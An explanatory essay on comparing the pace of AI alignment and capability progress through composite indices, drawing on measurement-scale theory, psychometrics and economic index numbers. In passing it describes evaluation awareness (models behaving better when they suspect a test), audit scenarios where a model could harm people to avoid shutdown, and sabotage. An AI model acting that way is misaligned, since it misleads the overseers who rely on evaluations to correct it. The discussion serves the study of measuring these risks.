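# Composite Indices for Comparing the Pace of AI Alignment and AI Capability Progress

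## What is being compared, and why

AI capability is what a model can do, such as repairing software or proving theorems. AI alignment concerns how the model behaves. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the goal as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Researchers test for both, and they often combine many test results into a single number, a composite index, which they track from one model to the next. A capability index summarises tests of ability, and an alignment index would do the same for tests of behaviour. Comparing the two should show which is growing faster. Some people in the field already claim that capability is, and others that alignment is, mostly without using such indices.

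### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, like a standardised exam. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, gives the early example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of 70,000 same-sized images of handwritten digits. If one team reported 95% on MNIST and another 98%, the difference was easy to interpret because both teams had used the same images. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) similarly tests language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

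To interpret a benchmark score, one needs to know what random guessing would score and the highest score a model could legitimately reach. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise. Headroom is the gap between a model's score and a perfect one, and a benchmark with no headroom left is saturated. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, and harder tests have replaced it. On one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% when the test was released in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

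All of these are tests of ability. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators give it tools, let it try many times, and sometimes train it further on the task. A test of conduct measures what the model tends to do by default, which Grey and Segerie call its propensity. Their review lists deception under both headings. A test of ability would check whether a model can construct a convincing lie, and a test of conduct would check whether it lies to a user after failing at a task. A very capable, well-aligned model would do well on the first test and almost never lie in the second. Grey and Segerie add a third property, control, meaning whether safeguards still hold when a model works against them. Control depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, so it fits awkwardly into an index of the model's conduct.

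Capability tests and conduct tests tend to err in opposite directions. A model that fails a capability test may only have lacked the right prompt or tools, and Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm a capability but never prove its absence. Capability scores therefore tend to be too low, although test questions that leak into training data can inflate them. Conduct scores are probably too high because of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Comparing the two kinds of score at face value therefore risks overstating alignment relative to capability.

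### Loss, time horizon and audits

Some measures of ability do not use exam questions. One is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text at the end of its first stage of training, when it learns to make such predictions across an enormous collection of documents. The formula is L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction underlies most other progress in AI, and wants developers to adopt the measure in common. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude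 models, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful and honest. Loss therefore measures one part of ability and contains next to no information about conduct.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures how long the tasks take people, and the models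 usually finish several times faster. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task.

These two measures can differ widely over the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose ninetyfold between the same models, from 4 minutes to roughly 6 hours. Most of the gain came after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not reflect it. The measured pace of capability growth therefore depends on the measure chosen, even before it is compared with alignment.

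The most prominent way to measure conduct is the automated audit. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model could prevent by harming people. The auditor tries to get the target to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this the best alignment metric to date but "very imperfect". One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found training data that made the model much quicker to suspect a test. With that data removed, the model was less suspicious and behaved better, so Leike thinks evaluation awareness accounts for only a small part of the measured improvement in Anthropic's models.

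### How to build an index

Any single test measures only a small part of alignment or capability and may be useless within a few years. Combining many tests reduces both problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves, points out that a composite index keeps working as long as some of its benchmarks have not saturated. Building an index takes four steps.

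The index-maker first chooses a bundle of benchmark tests. This choice determines what the index measures, whatever it is called. METR's tasks, for instance, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but quite different levels, so a bundle with more law or biology would yield a different number for the same model.

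Next, the scores need a common scale, because a percentage of correct answers cannot be added to a number of hours. One method fixes a low and a high anchor for each test and records how far a score lies between them. With anchors for MMLU at 25% (guessing) and 93% (the practical ceiling), GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 0.28 and GPT-4's 86.4% becomes 0.90. Rescaling alone turns a near doubling of the score into more than a tripling. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading autonomous systems, puts the low anchor at a well-tuned single model and the high anchor at a team of experts or the ceiling of the task. It recommends that index-makers publish both anchors and keep them fixed for a set period, so that they cannot change the scale to suit a result.

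The scores are then combined into an index using some kind of average, in which each component's weight states its importance relative to the others. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65. The *Kardashev-Style Scale* instead uses a geometric mean, C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …)^(1/W), where the x's are the rescaled scores, the w's their weights and W the sum of the weights. This gives 0.60 for the same two scores, and would give zero if either score were zero. The paper presents this as an advantage because it penalises lopsided systems. That is appealing for conduct, where an ordinary average would let good behaviour in forty tests make up for sabotage in one.

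Finally, the index-maker computes the index for each new model and tracks it over time. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years examined as over the two years before. We can make this comparison without knowing how much capability an ECI point represents. If a point represents the same amount in both periods, the unit cancels out when one growth rate is divided by the other. The growth rates of a capability index and an alignment index can't be compared this way, because the points on one have no known relation to the points on the other.

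### The rival claims

Leike and the computer scientist Boaz Barak agree that measured alignment has improved, but differ over how much improvement is enough. Leike thinks alignment is improving fast, and reports that models became much more aligned on automated audits within six months of 2025, though he also warns that capability may accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak accepts that newer models are better aligned but argues that alignment is falling behind because the improvement is too small for the rising stakes. Pachocki sets the bar higher still, worrying that progress in alignment may not "sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence, which implies that even equal growth could be too slow.

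As claims about a race, all of these assume that the two growth rates are comparable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the assumption out. Let C_AI(t) stand for the capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

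and it widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. Control in this sense is broader than a model's own conduct, but the arithmetic would be the same for alignment. Subtraction only works on quantities in the same unit. Sienicki and Sienicki say plainly that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that until someone supplies fixed and commensurate definitions G(t) is shorthand for an idea. They also caution against reading too much into the gap even if someone could measure it. Safeguards with a comfortable margin can stay adequate while it widens, and a gap that holds steady may have been unsafe all along.

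Several proposals from November 2026 give the question practical weight. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up. Anthropic already has a related threshold, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, that applies when aggregate capabilities advance at double the rate expected without significant help from AI.

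Anthropic's threshold compares capability with its own trend, so it does not need an alignment index. A milestone rule, by contrast, requires someone to decide how much alignment work a given step in capability calls for, which amounts to setting an exchange rate between the two. Milestones set too low would let capability outpace alignment while the rule appeared cautious, and milestones set too high would hold back useful systems for little gain in safety. The case for slowing down also rests on reasons that do not depend on which index is growing faster. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour a slowdown partly because they consider security inadequate and society unprepared.

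### Three difficulties

The two bundles of measures share no unit. Time horizons are measured in hours, the ECI in its own points, loss in log probability, and audits in a judge model's ratings. Even a single measure may not be comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per piece is lower for reasons unrelated to ability.

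The contents of both bundles also change. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU. METR has enlarged its set of tasks once and still warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Tests of conduct also saturate. *Alignment is not solved* puts agentic misalignment, harmful action by a model working on its own, at essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that score will not show any further progress.

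Some tests in the alignment and capability indices may measure the same thing. Grey and Segerie use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, but the overlap can occur without bad faith. Pachocki describes progress on alignment as "very intertwined" with general progress in AI, and cites training models on human feedback, which served as an alignment method and was also key to making the early AI assistants. A model that understands instructions better will follow them better, so its score for conduct will rise along with its score for ability. An alignment index made up largely of such tests would keep pace with capability almost automatically, even if the models' inclination to behave well had not changed.

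## When two growth rates can be compared

Only some comparisons between a capability index and an alignment index are valid without a shared unit. Which ones are valid depends on what the numbers on each index represent. They may only rank models from worse to better, equal differences between them may also represent equal amounts, or the index may have a zero that means none of the quantity being measured.

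### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, and ended up arguing over a loudness scale that two researchers had published in 1938. One of those researchers, Stevens, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

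On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any two can be swapped. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, they give an order, and any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences stand for equal amounts but the zero is a convention, so conversions have the form x′ = ax + b. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the size of the unit can be chosen and conversions have the form x′ = ax.

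Stevens drew a rule from this about which statistics to use. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates it with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so an analyst should rely only on results that are the same in both. By the same rule, a claim is meaningful only if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a doubling, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, or 36%. "It warmed up twice as much today as yesterday" passes because rises of 10 and 5 degrees Celsius are rises of 18 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit.

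Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging scores on them was strictly improper, but he allowed it a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. Some statisticians dislike his whole scheme for classifying scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software because they think this ignores decades of work on data analysis. Their objection concerns which calculations an analyst may run. A claim about growth has a narrower problem that no choice of software will fix. If the answer changes with an arbitrary unit, it partly reflects the choice of unit.

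### Growth on each type of scale

Percentage growth is meaningful on a ratio scale. The growth rate is (x₂ − x₁)/x₁, which stays the same if every x is multiplied by the same number. It has no unit, so we can compare the growth of unlike things. If wages rose by 10% and rainfall by 5%, wages grew faster, whether we measure wages in pounds or pence and rainfall in inches or millimetres.

On an interval scale percentage growth is meaningless. An index that goes from 100 to 110 has grown by 10%, but if its makers had added 100 to every score, the same progress would run from 200 to 210, or 5%. The ratio of two differences does survive. Under x′ = ax + b, the b drops out of each difference and the a cancels in the division:

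(x′₄ − x′₃)/(x′₂ − x′₁) = (x₄ − x₃)/(x₂ − x₁).

The claim "this index rose twice as fast in the past two years as in the two years before" can be true on an interval scale.

Saying that index A grew faster than index B is meaningful only if the two share a unit. Otherwise, each index can be rescaled by its own multiplier, say a for A and c for B, which multiplies the ratio of A's gain to B's by a/c. Since a and c are free choices, that ratio can take any positive value. If a capability index rises by 10 points and an alignment index by 5, making the alignment index's points a quarter of the size would turn its gain into 20, which is larger than the capability index's. Epoch AI set the scale of its capabilities index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes absolute slopes on that scale as meaningless.

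We can still compare how much each index sped up. If the capability growth rate doubled while the alignment growth rate rose by half, capability accelerated more in proportion, whatever units the indices use. But evidence that capability progress has sped up does not show that it is outpacing alignment. A car that goes from 10 to 20 miles an hour is still much slower than one that goes from 60 to 90, even though its speed rose by a larger proportion.

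If an index is only ordinal, we can't even compare its current growth rate with its past one. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores keeps the order but gives 100, 400 and 900, so progress appears to speed up. Taking square roots also keeps the order but gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, so progress appears to slow down. An ordinal index can show that the newest model is the best of the three, but not how fast the models improved.

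### From 40 to 60, and from 90 to 95

Suppose a capability score rises from 40% to 60% of tests passed over a year, while an alignment score rises from 90% to 95%. Here are four ordinary ways to compare the gains.

| Measure of the gain | Capability, 40% to 60% | Alignment, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 |
| Growth in passes | 50% | 5.6% |
| Fall in failures | 33% | 50% |
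| Change in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Capability gains far more than alignment when we measure progress in percentage points or passes. Alignment gains more when we measure it in failures, and the two almost tie in log-odds.

Comparing growth in passes and growth in failures can lead to different conclusions, even though both counts are on ratio scales. Each has a true zero, so percentage growth is meaningful for either. Stevens's rule therefore excludes bad comparisons but doesn't determine which good one to use. That choice has to depend on what one wants to know. Someone who pays a model to do work may care how many tasks it completes, while someone worried about sabotage will count failures and will also want to know how often people use the model. A 10% failure rate over a million tasks produces 100,000 failures. If the rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises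 to 500,000.

Log-odds seem like a fair compromise because counting failures instead of passes reverses only the sign of the change, not its size. The odds of passing are the pass rate divided by the failure rate. For capability they rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25, and for alignment from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.11. Taking natural logarithms, the log-odds rise by 0.81 for capability and 0.75 for alignment.

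However, this near-tie depends on using log-odds, which are the natural unit if the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic as the underlying quality improves. Statisticians also use other S-shaped curves, and the four percentages give no reason to choose one curve over another. With the cumulative normal curve, which looks almost the same as the logistic in the middle, the gains become 0.51 for capability and 0.36 for alignment. With the lopsided Gumbel curve, they are 0.58 and 0.72, so alignment is ahead.

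Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, an article on using pupils' scores to judge their teachers, points out that the number of right answers is a valid count, but when questions differ in difficulty, it does not measure achievement beyond that particular test. A model can therefore pass 50% more of these tests without its capability having grown by 50%, or by any definite percentage.

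### The gap between groups of schoolchildren

Education researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They ask, for example, whether the gap in reading scores between black and white American children opens before they start school or during it. This compares growth rates, because the gap widens when the higher-scoring group's scores rise faster. It should be easier than comparing capability with alignment, because both groups take the same test.

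Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found a modest Black-white test score gap at the start of kindergarten that widened sharply in the first years of school. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) examined how far this finding depended on the scaling of the tests. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. In one group of two children, one child has mastered no skills and the other has mastered two. In another group, one child has mastered one skill and the other two. A year later, every child has learned exactly one more. If we count skills, the gap between the groups has not changed. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, a large gap has vanished. If the second skill is the only one worth much, a large gap has opened.

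Bond and Lang took real data from two surveys. They used 11,414 children who entered kindergarten in 1998 from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), and about 2,800 scores in each grade from the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY). They defined the gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) in that grade. This removes the arbitrary unit and zero, so a linear rescaling makes no difference. They then searched by computer for rescalings that kept the scores in the same order and made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones.

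| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, published scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| ECLS-K, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| CNLSY, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
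| CNLSY, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The two surveys agree almost perfectly on the published scales, but the CNLSY gap could have grown by more than half a standard deviation, or shrunk, on other scales that rank the children in the same order.

The extreme scales are arguably contrived, since in the CNLSY they resemble staircases, with scores nearly constant on each step and large jumps between steps. Bond and Lang answer that tests with proficiency cut-offs work much like this, and that a staircase might suit kindergartners who differ only in a few important skills, such as recognising words. The scales chosen for prediction deserve more weight because nobody designed them to produce a striking result. In the CNLSY, such a scale turns a substantial widening into a slight narrowing. However, about 18% of third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, so the scale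 had to extend beyond the data used to build it.

The range is so wide partly because the early and late scores barely overlap. In the ECLS-K, about 95% of children entering kindergarten scored below the lowest score in third grade. Rescaling can therefore stretch or squeeze one end of the scale almost independently of the other. The same is largely true of AI models released several years apart, since the newer ones often outscore every older model.

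Tying the scores to something outside the test narrows the range. Bond and Lang's follow-up paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), rescaled scores by the amount of education those scores predicted. It found no racial component in how the gap evolved over the first eight years of school, and attributed the widening in earlier studies to measurement error in the early grades. But researchers still have to choose which outside measure to use and how to express it. Bond and Lang had already noted that a scale tied to wages will differ from one tied to the logarithm of wages.

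Even a mild rescaling can greatly change how two growth rates compare. Ballou examined the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in a southern US state and found that typical gains shrank from grade to grade. Ballou then curved the scale slightly so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year. To see the effect, Ballou compared how many points pupils needed to gain to keep their rank in the next grade. Between second and third grade, on the original scale, a pupil at the 90th percentile needed 0.95 times the gain of a pupil at the 10th percentile. On the curved scale, the same pupil needed 7.90 times the gain.

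### Does item response theory produce equal units?

The scores that Ballou rescaled came from item response theory, the statistical approach behind many large school tests. Epoch AI's index uses a similar model. The theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In one common version, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − δ))),

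where δ is the question's difficulty and α, its slope, describes how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If every question has the same slope, this is the Rasch model. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds = α(θ − δ), so a gain of 0.81 in log-odds is a gain of 0.81/α in ability. The near-tie in the example above would therefore carry over to the underlying qualities only if both tests had the same slope, and even then ability and good conduct would each have a unit of its own.

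If θ is on an interval scale, one can compare a capability index built this way with its own past values. If θ is only ordinal, an apparent acceleration may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

The simplest argument that θ is an interval scale assumes the logistic curve. Under that assumption, test data determine everything about θ except its zero and its unit, because predictions stay the same if we add a constant to both θ and δ, or multiply both by a positive constant and divide α by it. But if we let A = e^θ and D = e^δ, the Rasch model with a slope of 1 becomes P = A/(A + D), which makes identical predictions on a different scale. Three models at 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the A scale. Progress that is steady on the θ scale is therefore accelerating on the A scale, and both scales fit any test results equally well.

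Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, used a transformation of this general kind on six sets of test data. Harder questions had steeper slopes in these data, and Lord removed this correlation by changing the ability scale. In a later passage that Ballou quotes, Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the original scale.

The theory of conjoint measurement, which Ballou sets out, offers a better argument for equal units. Suppose that Ann does as well on a hard question as Bob does on an easier one. The step in ability from Bob to Ann then exactly offsets the step in difficulty between the questions. If the step from Carol to Dan offsets the same step in difficulty, the two steps in ability are equal. Chaining such steps together produces an interval scale, provided that the same steps come out equal whichever pair of questions is used to compare them. Transforming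 θ to e^θ keeps all the predictions but makes these equal steps unequal, so Ballou thinks that Lord's point does not by itself reduce θ to an ordinal scale.

However, conjoint measurement produces equal units of one particular property, which may not be the one people have in mind. Ballou imagines a firm that rotates workers among machines and records only the output of each pairing. A measurement theorist finds that the trade-offs between workers and machines are consistent, and derives an interval scale of productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is paying attention multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. An increase in attention from 25% to 50% is as large as one from 50% to 100% on the theorist's scale, but half as large on the engineer's. Both scales are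 legitimate, and the firm has to decide which it cares about. People using METR's time horizon face a similar choice between hours and the logarithm of hours.

Ballou also asked 108 colleagues and graduate students to compare two pupils. One can answer two of seven questions in basic arithmetic, and the other can answer two of seven in algebra, fractions and geometry. Respondents were asked which pupil must learn more mathematics to answer all seven. According to the Rasch model, the amounts are equal. Fifteen people chose that answer, while 47 thought the pupil with the harder questions had more to learn and 33 thought there was no determinate answer.

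Psychologists also dispute whether anyone has checked that abilities have equal units. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that researchers who build tests assume this without checking it, and hardly notice that they do. He would drop the charge if they openly admitted this. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of the complaint. They accept it for older methods of scoring tests but reject it for item response theory, whose users routinely check their models against data and often discard them. Such checks cannot isolate the assumption of equal units from the model's other assumptions, but they think the same is true of hypotheses throughout science.

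Michell replies that a good fit proves little when test-makers throw out the questions that fit badly. With enough effort, he says, one could assemble questions to fit any model. Ballou shares this worry and adds that each pupil answers too few questions for modest violations to show up. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) takes a position in between, accepting that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically yield a conjoint scale but holding that in principle it could.

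For AI indices, the sceptics have the stronger case. Epoch AI's model gives each benchmark its own slope, so the simple version of the conjoint argument does not apply. Ballou shows that a more elaborate version handles unequal slopes, but only if the data meet further conditions. A good fit to benchmark scores would not show that those conditions hold.

Unequal units hardly matter for many purposes, since ranking models requires only an order. Robert Thorndike, a leading figure in educational testing whom Bond and Lang quote, wrote in 1966 that unequal units usually do little harm in "rough and ready" studies but become much more serious with "something as fragile as a change score". The pace of AI progress is a change score, so one precaution is to recompute it on several reasonable scales and see whether the conclusion holds. Ballou warns that researchers who try this may accept as reasonable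 only the scales that preserve their original estimates, so it would help to name the alternative scales before computing the results.

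## Combining benchmarks into one number: formulas and weights

Economists also have to combine unlike things to measure economic growth. An economy produces steel, haircuts and thousands of other things that share no unit. Statisticians value each item at its price and compare the totals for two periods while holding prices fixed. The result, called a quantity index, is a ratio with no unit, and a ratio of 1.02 means that output rose by 2%. We could compare capability and alignment indices built this way if their makers found weights to use in place of prices.

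### Four formulas

Suppose an old AI model scored 20 on a coding test and 10 on a test of office work, and a new model scores 80 and 15. The coding score has quadrupled and the office-work score has risen by half, so the overall score should have grown by a factor of between 1.5 and 4. The exact factor depends on how much a point on each test is worth. Say a point on either test is worth 1 at first, but a coding point is worth only 0.25 by the time the new model appears.

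In the formulas below, q is a score and p is the value of a point. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates, Σ means a sum over all the tests, and s is a test's share of the total value at a given date.

| Index | Formula | What it holds fixed | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ | Values at the start | 95/30 = 3.17 times |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ | Values at the end | 35/15 = 2.33 times |
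| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | Starting values in one half, final values in the other | 2.72 times |
| Törnqvist | exp[Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) ln(q₁/q₀)] | The average of the starting and final value shares | 2.75 times |

At the starting values, the total rises 217%, from 20 + 10 = 30 to 80 + 15 = 95. At the final values, the coding scores are worth 5 and 20, so the total rises 133%, from 5 + 10 = 15 to 20 + 15 = 35. Growth is lower at the final values because coding, the score that grew most, is also the one whose points lost value. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, 95/30 and 35/15. The Törnqvist index averages the growth of the individual scores, giving coding a weight of 62%, the average of its shares of the total value at the start (67%) and the end (57%).

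All four results depend on treating scores as quantities, like tonnes of steel. A coding score of 80 has to represent four times as much coding as a score of 20, and at any one date every coding point has to be worth the same. This is reasonable if each point stands for one completed task from a representative list, but much less so if the last 20 tasks are far harder and more valuable than the first 20. The results also depend on where the scale's zero is set. If the coding test included enough trivial questions to give both models another 10 points, their scores would be 30 and 90, and the Laspeyres index would drop from 3.17 to about 2.6.

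### Choosing a formula

One way to choose a formula is to list the properties a good one should have and check which formulas have them. For example, the units of measurement should not affect the result. If the office-work test is marked out of 1,000 instead of 100, the scores become 100 and 150, each point's weight falls to a tenth of what it was, and the Laspeyres index is still 3.17. But an index that still gave every point a weight of 1 would now show growth of only 1.92 times.

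An index's results going forwards and then backwards in time should also multiply to 1. The Laspeyres index fails this time reversal test. From the new model back to the old one, it uses the new model's values and gives 15/35, or 0.43. Multiplying 3.17 by 0.43 gives 1.36, so a round trip appears to produce 36% growth even though the scores are back where they began. The Fisher index gives 2.72 forwards and 0.37 backwards, which multiply to 1. In the 1890s the Dutch economist Pierson was so upset that common formulas failed this test that he proposed giving up index numbers.

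In *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2021) lists twenty such tests and shows that only the Fisher index passes them all. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices fail three and the Törnqvist fails nine. However, Diewert does not consider this result conclusive, because statisticians disagree about which tests matter. The Törnqvist index does best on a different set of tests, designed for averages of individual price changes.

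None of the four formulas passes a further test, circularity, in general. This test requires growth from a first model to a third to equal growth from the first to the second multiplied by growth from the second to the third. Diewert shows that, given a few basic requirements, only a geometric average with constant weights passes. In the example, equal weights give growth of √(4 × 1.5), or 2.45 times. Constant weights keep comparisons consistent across a long series of models, but they become unrepresentative if the relative value of the benchmarks changes.

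The other way to choose a formula is to start from the index's purpose. In Diewert (2021), *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, that purpose is to measure how much better off a buyer has become. The theory assumes that the buyer gets the most benefit possible from a fixed budget, which means shifting money between items until the last pound spent on each brings the same benefit. If one item costs twice as much as another, one more unit of it must therefore bring twice the benefit, so prices indicate how much the buyer values an extra unit of each.

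Prices don't reveal the whole benefit function f, which gives the total benefit from every possible combination of items. Economists had long thought they would need to estimate f. In 1976 Diewert found a way around this for functions in which doubling every quantity doubles the benefit. A formula for f is flexible if it has enough adjustable constants to match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth function of this kind at a chosen point. Diewert called an index superlative if it exactly equals f(q₁)/f(q₀) for some flexible f.

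The Fisher index is superlative because it is exact when f is the square root of a quadratic. In the example, with x for the coding score and y for the office-work score, one such function is

f = √(x² + 116xy − 56y²).

At the old scores, an extra point on either test adds the same amount to f. At the new scores, an extra coding point adds a quarter as much as an extra office-work point. These are the values the example assumed. The function rises from about 134 to 365, a factor of 2.72, which is the Fisher result. The Fisher formula is useful because it lets us get this answer without working out f.

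The Törnqvist index is also superlative, and superlative indices usually give similar results, here 2.72 and 2.75. In *Economic Theory and BEA's Alternative Quantity and Price Indexes*, an explanation written for the US agency that calculates GDP, Triplett considers the two equally good in theory and recommends choosing between them on practical grounds. For benchmarks, the choice between these two formulas therefore matters much less than where the values of the points come from.

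### Weights without market prices

Benchmark points have no market price because nobody buys them. Customers pay for access to a whole model, and the price does not show how much they would pay for one with slightly better coding and slightly worse honesty. Diewert's argument therefore doesn't apply to benchmarks. An index-maker can put any weights into the Fisher formula, but the result measures a gain in benefit only if the weights reflect what an extra point is worth to someone.

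*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) defines a mashup index as a composite whose maker can choose the components and weights with little guidance from theory or practice. Its examples include rankings of countries by governance, ease of doing business and, in *Newsweek*, overall quality. Most indices of AI benchmarks also fit the definition. GDP is a composite too, but economists have a theory of what the prices it uses as weights should represent and how to correct them when markets are imperfect.

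Index-makers have several substitutes for prices, and they answer different questions.

| Weights | Where they come from | Question that the index answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The number of tests in the bundle | How did scores change on the average test? |
| Statistical | Correlations between test scores | How did the quality that the tests share change? |
| Expert | Judgements by a panel | How much progress was there on what the panel cares about? |
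| Economic value | The amount and value of work that uses each ability | How much more useful work can the model do? |
| Risk | The frequency and severity of each kind of failure | How much did expected harm change? |

Equal weighting is as much a choice as any other weighting. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. If an index has five coding tests and one honesty test, equal weights give coding five-sixths of the total. Index-makers often respond by giving less weight to tests whose results are highly correlated. The handbook warns against doing this mechanically, since two correlated measures may still capture different things. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website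 measured different activities, despite a correlation of 0.88.

Statistical methods often give more weight to measures that agree with the others. Epoch AI's index is broadly of this kind, since a model fitted to the scores determines how much each benchmark counts. Ravallion accepts this approach when all the components are imperfect measures of one underlying quality. If they measure distinct things, agreement is a poor guide to importance. For example, a sabotage test might correlate with nothing else in a set of alignment benchmarks and so receive almost no weight, although many people would consider it the most important test in the set.

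Experts can set weights based on what each test measures. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the index-maker averages the results. The OECD handbook recommends using it for at most 10 to 12 indicators because more would make the task too demanding. It also notes that experts may give more points to whatever they think needs urgent action than to what is important. For the broadest choices, such as how much the environment should count against the economy, it suggests treating ordinary voters as the experts. How much safety should count relative to usefulness seems to be such a choice.

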